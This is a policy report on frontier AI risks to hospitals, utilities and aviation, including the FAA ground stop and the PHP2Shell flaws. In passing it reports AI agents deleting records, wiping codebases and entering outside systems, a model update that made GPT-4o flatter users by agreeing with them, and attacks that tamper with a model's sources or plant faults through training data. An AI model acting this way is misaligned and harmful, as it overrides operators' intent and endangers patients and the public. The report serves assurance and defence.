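# Assurance and incident reporting for hospitals, utilities and other critical services that depend on frontier AI

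## How frontier AI failures can reach hospitals and utilities

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available, and the agents and products that companies build on them. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by running commands, editing records or sending messages. Over the past few years, hospitals, power and water utilities, banks and transport agencies have started using frontier AI in their daily work, mostly for writing and searching and much less for running equipment. Only a few companies train the models, so a fault in one model can affect many organisations on the same day. Models need to be checked before a hospital or utility relies on them, and their failures need to be reported.

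A critical service is one whose interruption endangers life, health or the economy, such as hospital care, electricity, water, payments or air traffic control. US law defines "critical infrastructure" similarly. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2001 statute limits the term to systems whose loss would do debilitating damage to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

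The developer is the company that trains a frontier model. A vendor builds a product on someone else's model and sells it. The operator is the hospital, utility, bank or agency that runs the critical service. An operator can buy from the developer directly, but often it gets the model as part of a vendor's product, and then it may have no contract with the developer.

Assurance is evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is gathered before and during use, and is open to independent checking. For example, a hospital has some assurance if it tests a note-writing tool on several hundred of its own consultations and lets an outsider examine the results. An incident report is a mandatory or voluntary notice of a failure or near miss, sent to an authority or a shared database. Laws differ on what counts as an incident, and later sections cover each definition.

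### How far critical services use frontier models

Hospitals have used software that predicts illness for decades, and figures for "AI adoption" often mix that older machine learning with frontier models. Each older model does one job, such as warning of sepsis. It is trained on the records of a defined group of patients and loses accuracy as the patients change, so hospitals monitor such models one by one, as *Large language models require a new form of oversight* explains. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draft a discharge letter, answer a question about a drug and write computer code without separate training for each task. Hospital surveys call the two kinds predictive and generative AI. Survey figures for generative AI are the closest available measure of frontier AI use, but they are rough because they also count hospitals that run small or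 old language models.

The best numbers come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI built into their records system in 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69 percent used predictive AI. The 77 percent figure also includes generative AI that isn't built into the records system. Counting only built-in generative AI, the share of hospitals nearly doubled, from 31.5 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025.

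The leading use was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note; 73 percent of hospitals had it. Some other uses are more closely tied to treatment. About a third of hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries, a third used it to summarise charts for nurses changing shift, and 32 percent ran a chatbot for patients. Individual doctors have adopted AI at a similar pace. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80 percent of 1,692 physicians used AI at work, and nearly 40 percent used it to summarise research and standards of care. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a survey by Doximity, a company that sells software to doctors, in which more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November.

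Hospitals' checks on AI have lagged behind their adoption of it. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, and the firm KLAS Research found significant gaps in how hospitals validate AI and in their environments for testing it, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026).

The figures for utilities come from consultancies and analysts and need to be read with more care. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62 percent of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53 percent use it to monitor equipment and predict repairs, but older machine learning has long done these jobs. S&P Global reported on different kinds of AI separately. It found that 35 percent of energy and utility companies called generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, while 27 percent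 said so of agents and 23 percent of pattern recognition. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that utilities are adopting AI quickly for forecasting and planning but hardly at all for autonomous control in real time. This is compatible with S&P Global's figure for agents, because a company can integrate agents fully into its billing and procurement and keep them out of the control room. Language models used in or near the control room mostly advise operators. For example, EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, offers a tool that lets operators ask plain-English questions about a flood of alarms and lists the urgent ones first.

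The evidence on banks is descriptive. According to a 2024 US Treasury report cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, financial institutions have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade and increasingly use it for cybersecurity and writing code. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts an AI failure at a bank, which might produce a needless fraud alert, with one in a utility's control system, which might cut off power or water. This contrast probably understates the risk at banks, since payments are also a critical service and code written with a model's help can end up in the systems that process them.

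### Five channels, unevenly documented

A frontier AI failure can reach a critical service in five ways. The model can become unavailable. It can give wrong output that staff accept. An AI agent can misuse access it was given. An attacker can manipulate the AI system through its data or inputs. An attacker can also use AI to attack a service, even one that uses no AI itself.

The broadest survey of the evidence is *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defence, 65 with compromise through data, models and suppliers, 40 with the loss of human control, and only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. They warn that these counts show how much has been written about each topic, not how often failures occur.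 For a companion study, *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators, who described leaked documents and privacy breaches but no major incident. On this evidence, the harm that operators can document is mostly leaked data, and a frontier model failure that cuts off care, power or water is still a projection.

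### Loss of the model

A model can become unavailable because the developer's service fails, a data centre loses power, a network link breaks, or the developer or a government withdraws it. A hospital's note-writing tool might stop on a busy Monday morning, and doctors would have to go back to typing their notes. How well a service copes depends on its fallback, which is how it keeps running without its AI system, whether by hand, with older software or with another model. Fallbacks become less reliable when nobody uses them. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in.

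Operators will notice a loss of service sooner than any other failure, because requests time out, error messages pile up and answers slow down. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises hospital departments to track response time and availability alongside clinical errors, and to set thresholds in advance for investigating or suspending a tool. A partial loss is harder to spot. If a vendor's product switches to a weaker backup model, it keeps answering, and the operator may see only a change in speed or quality.

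The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions in data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. This is a forecast, and the nearest precedents are large outages at cloud companies. Pendleton and colleagues believe those outages bore out risks they described in 2024. They also point out that the dependence is circular, because critical services need AI, AI needs data centres, and data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A utility that relied on a remote model to restore supply after a blackout could lose access to the model in the same blackout. The cause of a stoppage is also not always clear at first, as shown by the November 2026 halt of US flights, which the next section discusses.

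### Wrong output that staff accept

Sometimes an AI system runs normally but produces wrong content. For example, it might leave a blood thinner out of a discharge summary. If a tired doctor signs the summary without noticing, the patient's family physician may never learn of the drug. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output and miss its errors, existed before language models, but Thapa and colleagues think frontier models make it worse because they are more widely used and their output is persuasive.

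A tool can also change after it has passed its tests. Developers update models continually, and *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for shifts in behaviour that follow from updates the provider does not announce. Versions of a model with the same name can behave differently. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports different scores on medical questions for the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5. It also describes an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o agree with almost anything users proposed, which in a medical conversation could mean agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. That fault appeared in the chat product but never in the programming interface on which vendors build, so GPT-4o behaved differently depending on which of the two people used.

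An update may change a model in subtler ways than its accuracy. According to *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, it can alter how the model frames risk or when it tells a patient to seek urgent help, and local teams, who see only inputs and outputs, cannot reliably detect a silent change of version. Medical laboratories have long handled this kind of problem by running control samples whose results they already know. A hospital can similarly put a fixed set of questions to its tool every week and compare the answers. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* adds that laboratories should record the exact version they validated, retest after substantial updates, and distinguish those updates from local changes, such as a new analyser or a different mix of patients, which can also make a tool's results less reliable.

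Staff are the other source of warning, and a weaker one than managers may hope. At a European university hospital, Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that began with a one-month pilot among 28 physicians and then spread to 1,028 users, who held 14,910 conversations in five months. As use became routine, the volume of feedback fell. Silence from users can mean that a tool is working well or that people have stopped looking, and Yuksel recommends automated monitoring to complement voluntary reports. (This hospital runs an open model on its own machines, so no outside developer can change it overnight. Few hospitals have gone that way.)

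The documented cases of decline concern older models more than frontier ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a predictive model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. Its false positives rose over time, while the share of its alerts that proved correct fell. There is good evidence that frontier models' behaviour shifts between versions, but much less evidence that a shift has injured a patient. This is partly because such an injury looks like an ordinary clinical error unless somebody checks the version history.

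### An agent that misuses its access

An agent needs permissions to be useful, such as permission to open the records system, change a work order or send a purchase request. Misuse is anything the agent does with those permissions that the operator did not intend. For example, a water utility might ask an agent to tidy its maintenance schedule. The agent finds two entries for the same pump inspection and deletes both as duplicates, so the inspection never happens. No alarm goes off, because the agent used a valid account that was allowed to delete entries.

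Signs of an AI failure appear in the logs as bulk deletions, changes that match no human request, or an agent's account opening systems unrelated to its task. Someone has to read those logs quickly. Thapa and colleagues describe a gap between how fast AI systems act and how fast people can check and approve their actions, and some actions can't be undone by the time a supervisor sees them.

Agents have done damage in ordinary companies. RAND lists cases in which they wiped whole codebases, and cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already well into adopting AI claimed a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Critical services have so far been more cautious. The Australian operators told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that they saw no unapproved agents, only people chatting with a model. But those interviews ended in April 2026, and more than a quarter of energy and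 utility companies in S&P Global's survey called agents fully integrated, so the interview findings may soon be out of date. A later section covers cases in which models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests.

### An attack through data or inputs

An attacker without access to a utility's equipment may still be able to tamper with the information its AI system uses. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company that runs a high-voltage grid buys an AI assistant to help sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, notes on the grid's layout and supplier advisories, and someone tampers with one of these sources. During a busy shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks like standard procedure. The action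 strains neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows recovery.

Tampering can also happen earlier, in the data a model learns from. A model with a fault planted this way may pass ordinary tests, because the fault appears only under conditions the tests don't include.

Control room staff might notice that a recommendation departs from the written procedure, or that it relies on a document that changed last week and that nobody can trace to an author. If the assistant does not show its sources, staff see little more than a confidently worded suggestion. Researchers understand the mechanism reasonably well, but the grid case is a constructed example, and harm to a critical service through this channel is still a projection.

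### An attack made with AI

A small water utility that doesn't use AI can still be harmed by attackers who do. Attackers use models to research targets, write convincing messages to staff and adapt known techniques to new systems, all of which used to take more time and skill. Thapa and colleagues find the evidence strongest for attacks in which AI assists people or acts with partial independence, and weaker for AI that compromises critical infrastructure by itself. Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines, still has some protection because an intruder needs to know the particular site and process. Models make this easier but don't eliminate the difficulty.

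The first problem for defenders is a shortage of time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hospitals and utilities have to patch such flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders raced to do this in October 2026 during PHP2Shell, a scare over flaws in the web language PHP. To a utility, an AI-assisted attack looks like any other. Staff may see an odd login, an email that is slightly too well informed, or an attempt to exploit a flaw very soon after its publication. These signs may not reveal that a model helped, so a utility may file an accurate incident report that never mentions AI.

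### Common-cause failure

Any of these failures is worse when it affects many operators at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure when one cause disables several systems that people had assumed were independent. Here, the cause is a model, vendor or network that the operators share.

Suppose that 20 hospitals in a region each lose their AI tool on one day in 100. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least five hospitals lose their tools on the same given day is about 1.4 in a million. If all 20 tools run on one model and fail only when that model fails, all 20 hospitals lose them together on one day in 100.

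| How the 20 hospitals lose their tool | Average number without it per day | Days on which five or more lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 | about 1.4 in a million, or once in 2,000 years |
| Together, through one shared model | 0.2 | 1 in 100, or between three and four a year |
| One-tenth of each hospital's losses shared, the rest independent | 0.2 | about 1 in 1,000, or roughly once in three years |

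The average is the same in every row, so an operator that looks only at its own record of outages cannot tell which row applies to it. The difference is large for the region, because ambulances can take patients to neighbouring hospitals when one or two slow down, but not when all 20 slow down at once. This matters even when the sharing is only partial, as the last row shows.

The best argument for sharing a model is that a big developer may well run a more reliable service than 20 small suppliers would. But for days with five or more hospitals down to be as rare as they would be with independent tools, the shared model would have to fail about 7,000 times less often than the separate tools. How much this matters depends on the fallback. If doctors can type their own notes with an hour's delay, an outage only slows their work.

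The reasoning behind the outage arithmetic also applies to a bad update, and sharing a model makes the resulting errors harder to detect. A hospital that suspects its tool might compare its summaries with those from another hospital. If both use the same model, both sets of summaries may leave out the same kind of information, and their agreement will look like evidence that nothing is missing.

Thapa and colleagues describe shared models as a way for one compromise to reach many operators simultaneously. They acknowledge that evidence of such spread is sparse, which they attribute to the difficulty of observing it. Hospitals' reliance on shared vendors is easier to observe. Of the hospitals Richwine and colleagues studied, 53 percent used records software from Epic. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77 percent got it solely from their records vendor.

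### Dependence the operator cannot see

An operator would need to know which models it relies on to place itself in that table, and many do not. Part of the reason is shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval or knowledge. Of the 27 operators in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study, 26 described it as common, and the one exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of staff were involved. Most used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations or get help with code, and so did administrators with wide system privileges. Several operators found that staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. At one operator, monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

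Staff were rarely reckless; they wanted to get work done, and approved tools came late or did less. Bans therefore have limits, because staff can photograph a screen and carry on with a phone, where the employer sees nothing. The interviews were with senior people, who may miss what happens on the front line, and did not cover hospitals or banks. Hospitals are unlikely to control AI use much better. Doximity, announcing its survey of physicians, said in the headline that few of them had clear rules for the AI they used.

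When staff use AI tools without management's knowledge, known as shadow AI, an outage or a bad update can disrupt departments that management believes don't use AI. A department's reports may take twice as long on the day a public chatbot goes down. If the chatbot gives wrong advice instead, no log connects the advice to the decision that followed it.

Vendors also add to operators' dependence on frontier AI. Participants in the Australian study described suppliers who switched on AI features in products the operator already owned, before anyone had assessed those features. Operators can seldom tell from such a product's label whose model it uses. When staff at one operator asked for ChatGPT or Claude, they were told they could turn on some of those models within Microsoft Copilot, the approved tool. Copilot and a public chatbot can therefore rely on the same model, even though they look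 like a main system and a backup.

An inventory of the models, data and suppliers behind each product would help. Such inventories have been proposed under the name AI bill of materials, but Thapa and colleagues judge the tools for producing them immature. In the hospital survey, Richwine and colleagues asked whether each hospital's AI came from its records vendor, another company or its own staff. Among hospitals with generative AI, about 85 percent had some from an outside company other than the records vendor, and 29 percent had some they called their own, most of it probably adapted from commercial models. Because the researchers did not ask which developer's model each tool used, even the best national figures cannot show how many hospitals would lose a tool if one model failed.

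## The November 2026 halt of US flights and the search for its cause

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped nearly all US departures for more than four hours. That week it had been extending an AI planning tool to all its high-altitude control centres, and people asked whether AI had caused the halt. The evidence points to a badly installed router. Hospitals and utilities will face the same question after their own breakdowns, and many could not answer it because they don't know where they use AI.

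### The afternoon of 13 November

The problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's Q&A page *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA has 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. At 17 of them, radar and communications signals cut in and out on both main and backup lines, Associated Press reported in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

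The FAA ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off, because controllers could no longer rely on their radar and radio, though neither was lost completely. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and medical, critical cargo and law enforcement flights could still depart. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the stop lasted from about 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m., or 4 hours and 21 minutes. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* gives about five hours, perhaps because it counts from the first signs of trouble. By either figure, it was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001.

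Published counts of the affected flights range from 827 to nearly 20,000, mostly because the sources counted different things. The 827 flights had diverted to other airports by 7:05 that evening. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports more than 10,000 flights delayed on the Friday. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports more than 18,000 flights disrupted and 1.5 million passengers affected over three days. Its flight figure seems to combine delays and cancellations.

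Two other counts of cancellations are hard to reconcile with the FAA's. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) gives nearly 10,000, and *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) gives nearly 20,000. Richardson's total may cover more days or include some delays.

### Why suspicion fell on SMART

The FAA had used the AI tool, called SMART, over Washington since 21 September. Two days before the ground stop, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reported that it was going nationwide. Lawmakers had asked for a pause in the Washington rollout, and *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) mentions their concerns about testing and oversight. SMART had just reached all the centres when they lost reliable radar and radio, but little apart from that timing connected it with the failure.

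SMART is an advisory platform that brings together 200 data streams and recommends changes to how the FAA manages airspace and how flights are scheduled, according to an FAA announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Traffic managers use it to anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). It might, for example, suggest sending a flight around a storm before a queue builds up. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that it helped reroute 180 flights over Washington, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The programme costs $875 million, and critics quoted by Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, think it won't solve the bigger problems of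 air traffic control.

It is unclear whether SMART uses a frontier model. Descriptions of it as "AI-powered" or "AI-assisted" could equally refer to older machine learning methods, which are well suited to forecasting congestion.

At a briefing that evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened." He said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft near airports and at high altitude. That separation makes it unlikely that SMART corrupted controllers' screens. But the fault was in the telecommunications network that carries data to those screens, and in Ryan's account Duffy did not say whether SMART's 200 data streams also use that network.

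The symptoms are better evidence than the assurance that SMART did not cause the halt. A fault in SMART would give traffic managers bad advice about routes, and following it might cause delays, but it would not make radio links cut in and out at 17 centres.

### A router in El Dorado

The FAA at first gave only "communication issues" as the reason for the stop. Within hours, sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash, while officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing equipment. Ryan reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said nothing so far pointed to a cyberattack or interference by AI. Mullin also said that the investigation was continuing.

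By 15 November the FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and to a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs data through a network. According to Hanson, the agency described roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, which is strong evidence that the fault originated there. The FAA then switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other routers made by Juniper and stopped installing new ones.

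Finding out why the router had malfunctioned took longer. On 20 November it was still unclear whether the cause was faulty hardware, tampering or an installation mistake, according to a New York Times report cited in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026). Ten days later L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit. The company had asked a router manufacturer for a software change.

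FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee a less flattering account on 1 December. Technicians first tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. When they returned on 13 November, it still could not configure itself, because the main fibre line had a flaw. The installer "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, setting off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the signals spread across the network. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that the contractor triggered the stop by accident while trying to solve a network problem. Bedford called the bad installation the preliminary root cause, according to *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026).

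HPE, which owns Juniper, disputes any blame. It told Burke that its device performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that another company makes the router that needs new software.

L3Harris has a contract to protect, HPE has routers to sell, and Duffy, who nearly doubled the FAA's funding request to $50 billion after the stop, has a reason to stress the network's age. They nevertheless agree that work on new network equipment set off a flood of messages that older equipment could not handle. They disagree about how much the installer, the fibre line and the mismatch between routers each contributed. It is unclear why a fault at a remote site could reach 17 centres.

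Nothing published points to SMART or any other AI system as the cause. However, L3Harris's statement does not mention whether anyone used an AI tool to prepare the router's settings. There is no sign of such shadow AI in El Dorado, but someone would have to ask the technicians to be sure.

### The other outages

The ground stop came amid outages at Microsoft 365, the workplace software company Workday, Chase bank and United Airlines. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, notes that the organisations themselves said none of these was an attack. Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor and former Pentagon official, lists the causes as a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug.

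Of the stated causes, the router installation was the FAA's. Goldstein does not match the other causes to companies, and other sources identify only Microsoft's. According to Barmann, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "perfect storm" of events that set off a "latent bug" in the company's internal infrastructure. Konkel reports that officials saw no connection between Microsoft's outage and the ground stop. None of the stated causes was a malfunctioning AI system.

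### Did AI contribute indirectly?

AI might still have played a part by making companies change their systems faster. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) argues that AI finds security flaws faster than people can investigate them, so companies hurry to install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws, and some of the hurried fixes break things.

There is good evidence that companies are under pressure to install fixes quickly. According to Barmann, Nadella said that Microsoft's AI tools find flaws at "breakneck" speed, and that the company now has to deploy fixes at once where it used to test them more carefully. Companies used to install fixes on weekend nights, when few people were online, but now do it midweek. Goldstein recalls letting patches "bake in", which meant waiting to see whether they broke something at another company first, and thinks nobody can wait any more. Microsoft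 fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November.

It is harder to show that this pressure caused a particular outage. The FAA outage doesn't fit that explanation. L3Harris was replacing copper lines that it calls "increasingly unsupportable", the programme was already more than 70 percent complete, and no account mentions a security flaw. Forcing an installation through is hasty, but technicians did that long before AI.

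It is unclear whether a rushed patch triggered the bug in Microsoft's case. Nadella described the rush to patch and the latent bug in the same appearance but, by Barmann's account, did not say that one had caused the other. Goldstein's "months-old fix" could support either side, since a fix rushed out in August could still fail in November. A disaster-recovery test has no obvious link to patching.

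The most direct evidence comes from the Washington Sun. According to VandeHei and Allen's account of its report, bank executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that rushed patches for AI-discovered flaws contributed to some of that week's outages. These people were in a position to know, but the reported claim does not identify which outages, and bank executives would probably rather blame a new threat than old maintenance problems.

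The outages may instead have been unrelated. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a New York magazine column by John Herrman that says the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". How plausible this is depends on how often big outages normally happen. If 200 organisations were prominent enough for their outages to make national news, and each had one every two years at random, five or more outages would fall in the same week two or three times a year. With only 50 such organisations, it would happen less than once a century. No one seems to have published the real rate. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one, which makes any cluster seem larger.

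The indirect argument is plausible for the banks and possible for Microsoft, but it fails for the ground stop. A firmer conclusion would require each company to disclose which change preceded its outage, why it made the change, whether AI had found the underlying flaw, and which tests it skipped.

### What it takes to rule AI in or out

Investigators need four things to decide whether AI caused a failure, and the FAA had most of them to some degree.

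| Evidence | What it can show | What existed after 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| A record of where AI is connected | Whether AI could have reached the part that failed | Duffy's assurance that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM |
| Logs | What each system did, and when | Network data that let the FAA count connection attempts and trace them to two sites |
| A history of changes | What people altered shortly before the failure | The dates of both attempts to install the router, and of SMART's expansion |
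| An independent investigator | Whether the other evidence is complete and honestly read | Homeland Security's findings and a House committee's inquiry, with the technical work done by the FAA, L3Harris and suppliers |

The history of changes alone could not have identified the cause. It showed two possible causes, a router switched on that day and an AI tool extended that week, and their timing was not enough to determine which was responsible. The network data settled the question, but only after hours of analysis while the country's flights waited. Duffy later criticised L3Harris for being slow to find and contain the problem.

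Most operators would find this kind of search harder with a frontier model. The router sat in a building in Arkansas, and technicians knew when they had installed it. A hospital's note-writing tool may run on a developer's computers, and the developer may update the model without announcing it. To investigate a failure, the hospital would need a record of which version answered each request, what the request contained, what the model returned and what staff did with it. If the tool is an agent, the hospital also needs a log of every action taken under the agent's account. Only the vendor or developer can supply some of these records, so the hospital has to secure access to them in its contract before anything goes wrong.

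Independence was the weakest of the four. The FAA both operates air traffic control and regulates aviation, and it worked out the cause with the contractor whose installation was in question. An outside investigator can help find the cause of such a failure. Hanson reports that after an FAA outage delayed 820 flights in 2009, the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris.

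### Aviation's investigators and confidential reports

Aviation has an independent accident investigator and mandatory flight recorders, which most users of AI lack. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents and some serious incidents. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator, and it publishes its findings. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which helps separate the search for a cause from disputes over liability. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so investigators start with data that nobody selected after the crash. A similar rule for AI tools would require operators to retain inputs, outputs and version numbers for a fixed period.

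However, the board deals mainly with aircraft, and a ground network failure does not automatically involve it. The same would be true of an AI tool that caused long delays without endangering a flight.

The other institution is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of errors and near misses from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs it, so the FAA does not learn who filed a report. People who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, except after accidents or crimes. This gives them a reason to describe mistakes that no one else noticed.

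Such reports could reveal AI failures that don't cause accidents. If SMART recommended a dangerous route and a traffic manager rejected it, there would be no crash to investigate and perhaps no delay. A voluntary report might be the only record outside the tool's own logs, and twenty similar reports from different centres would suggest a fault in the tool. The failed installation of 21 October was a similar warning, more than three weeks before the ground stop.

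Government watchdogs had warned for years that the FAA's old technology might fail, according to CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions*.

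## AI-found software flaws and AI models that entered outside systems

In 2026, organisations faced risks from frontier AI that they had not deployed. Researchers used AI models to find serious flaws in software that much of the world runs, and models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI broke into outside organisations' systems.

### How an old bug became an emergency

The web language PHP runs on the servers behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider without a password run commands on a server.

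A developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many add-ons, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure". Greig (2026) is harsher, reporting in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials decided in 2024 not to act at all.

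AI-assisted research showed how dangerous the flaw was. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models the company otherwise restricts. The security firm Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July, and twelve days later one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. Three groups reported the fault within two weeks of one another, so attackers with similar models could probably find it too.

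The maintainers spent the next ten weeks preparing a fix in secret, but the secrecy broke down in the last few days. Secrecy is normal in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately, and everyone involved waits until an agreed date to publish, so that defenders have the fix by the time attackers learn of the flaw.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
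| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers start circulating online |
| 20 October | PHP's security team announces a critical release for the next day |
| 21 October, early | The software distributor Chainguard publishes files containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's record of the attempt on 17 October. Either word leaked earlier than the maintainers realised, or somebody else had found the flaw. Several people then made matters worse, mostly by accident. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. A forum user broke the embargo without knowing there was one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard had received the fix in advance, and the foundation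 complained that attackers could study Chainguard's files before any other PHP user had the fix. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Banks and airlines in Japan suspended services, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

### Many attempts, few confirmed break-ins

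The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. These counts are evidence of great interest among attackers but a poor measure of damage, because one person with a script can try the same attack on a huge number of servers.

On 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan told reporters they had not seen an attack succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the flaws had proved harder to exploit than the agency had expected. But a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher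 had deliberately left vulnerable.

Other coverage was more alarming. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) described attackers as actively weaponising the flaws, and the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) referred to an exploit that "ravages servers". Some of the disagreement is probably about whether an attempt counts as exploitation. There is evidence of a great many attempts but few confirmed successes, although a careful intruder might go unnoticed for months. The shutdowns may be one reason so few attacks succeeded, so the low number doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

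The danger also continued after October. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive fixes. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Operators that had updated promptly had to update again in November, when PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of these flaws came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

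### A faster supply of flaws

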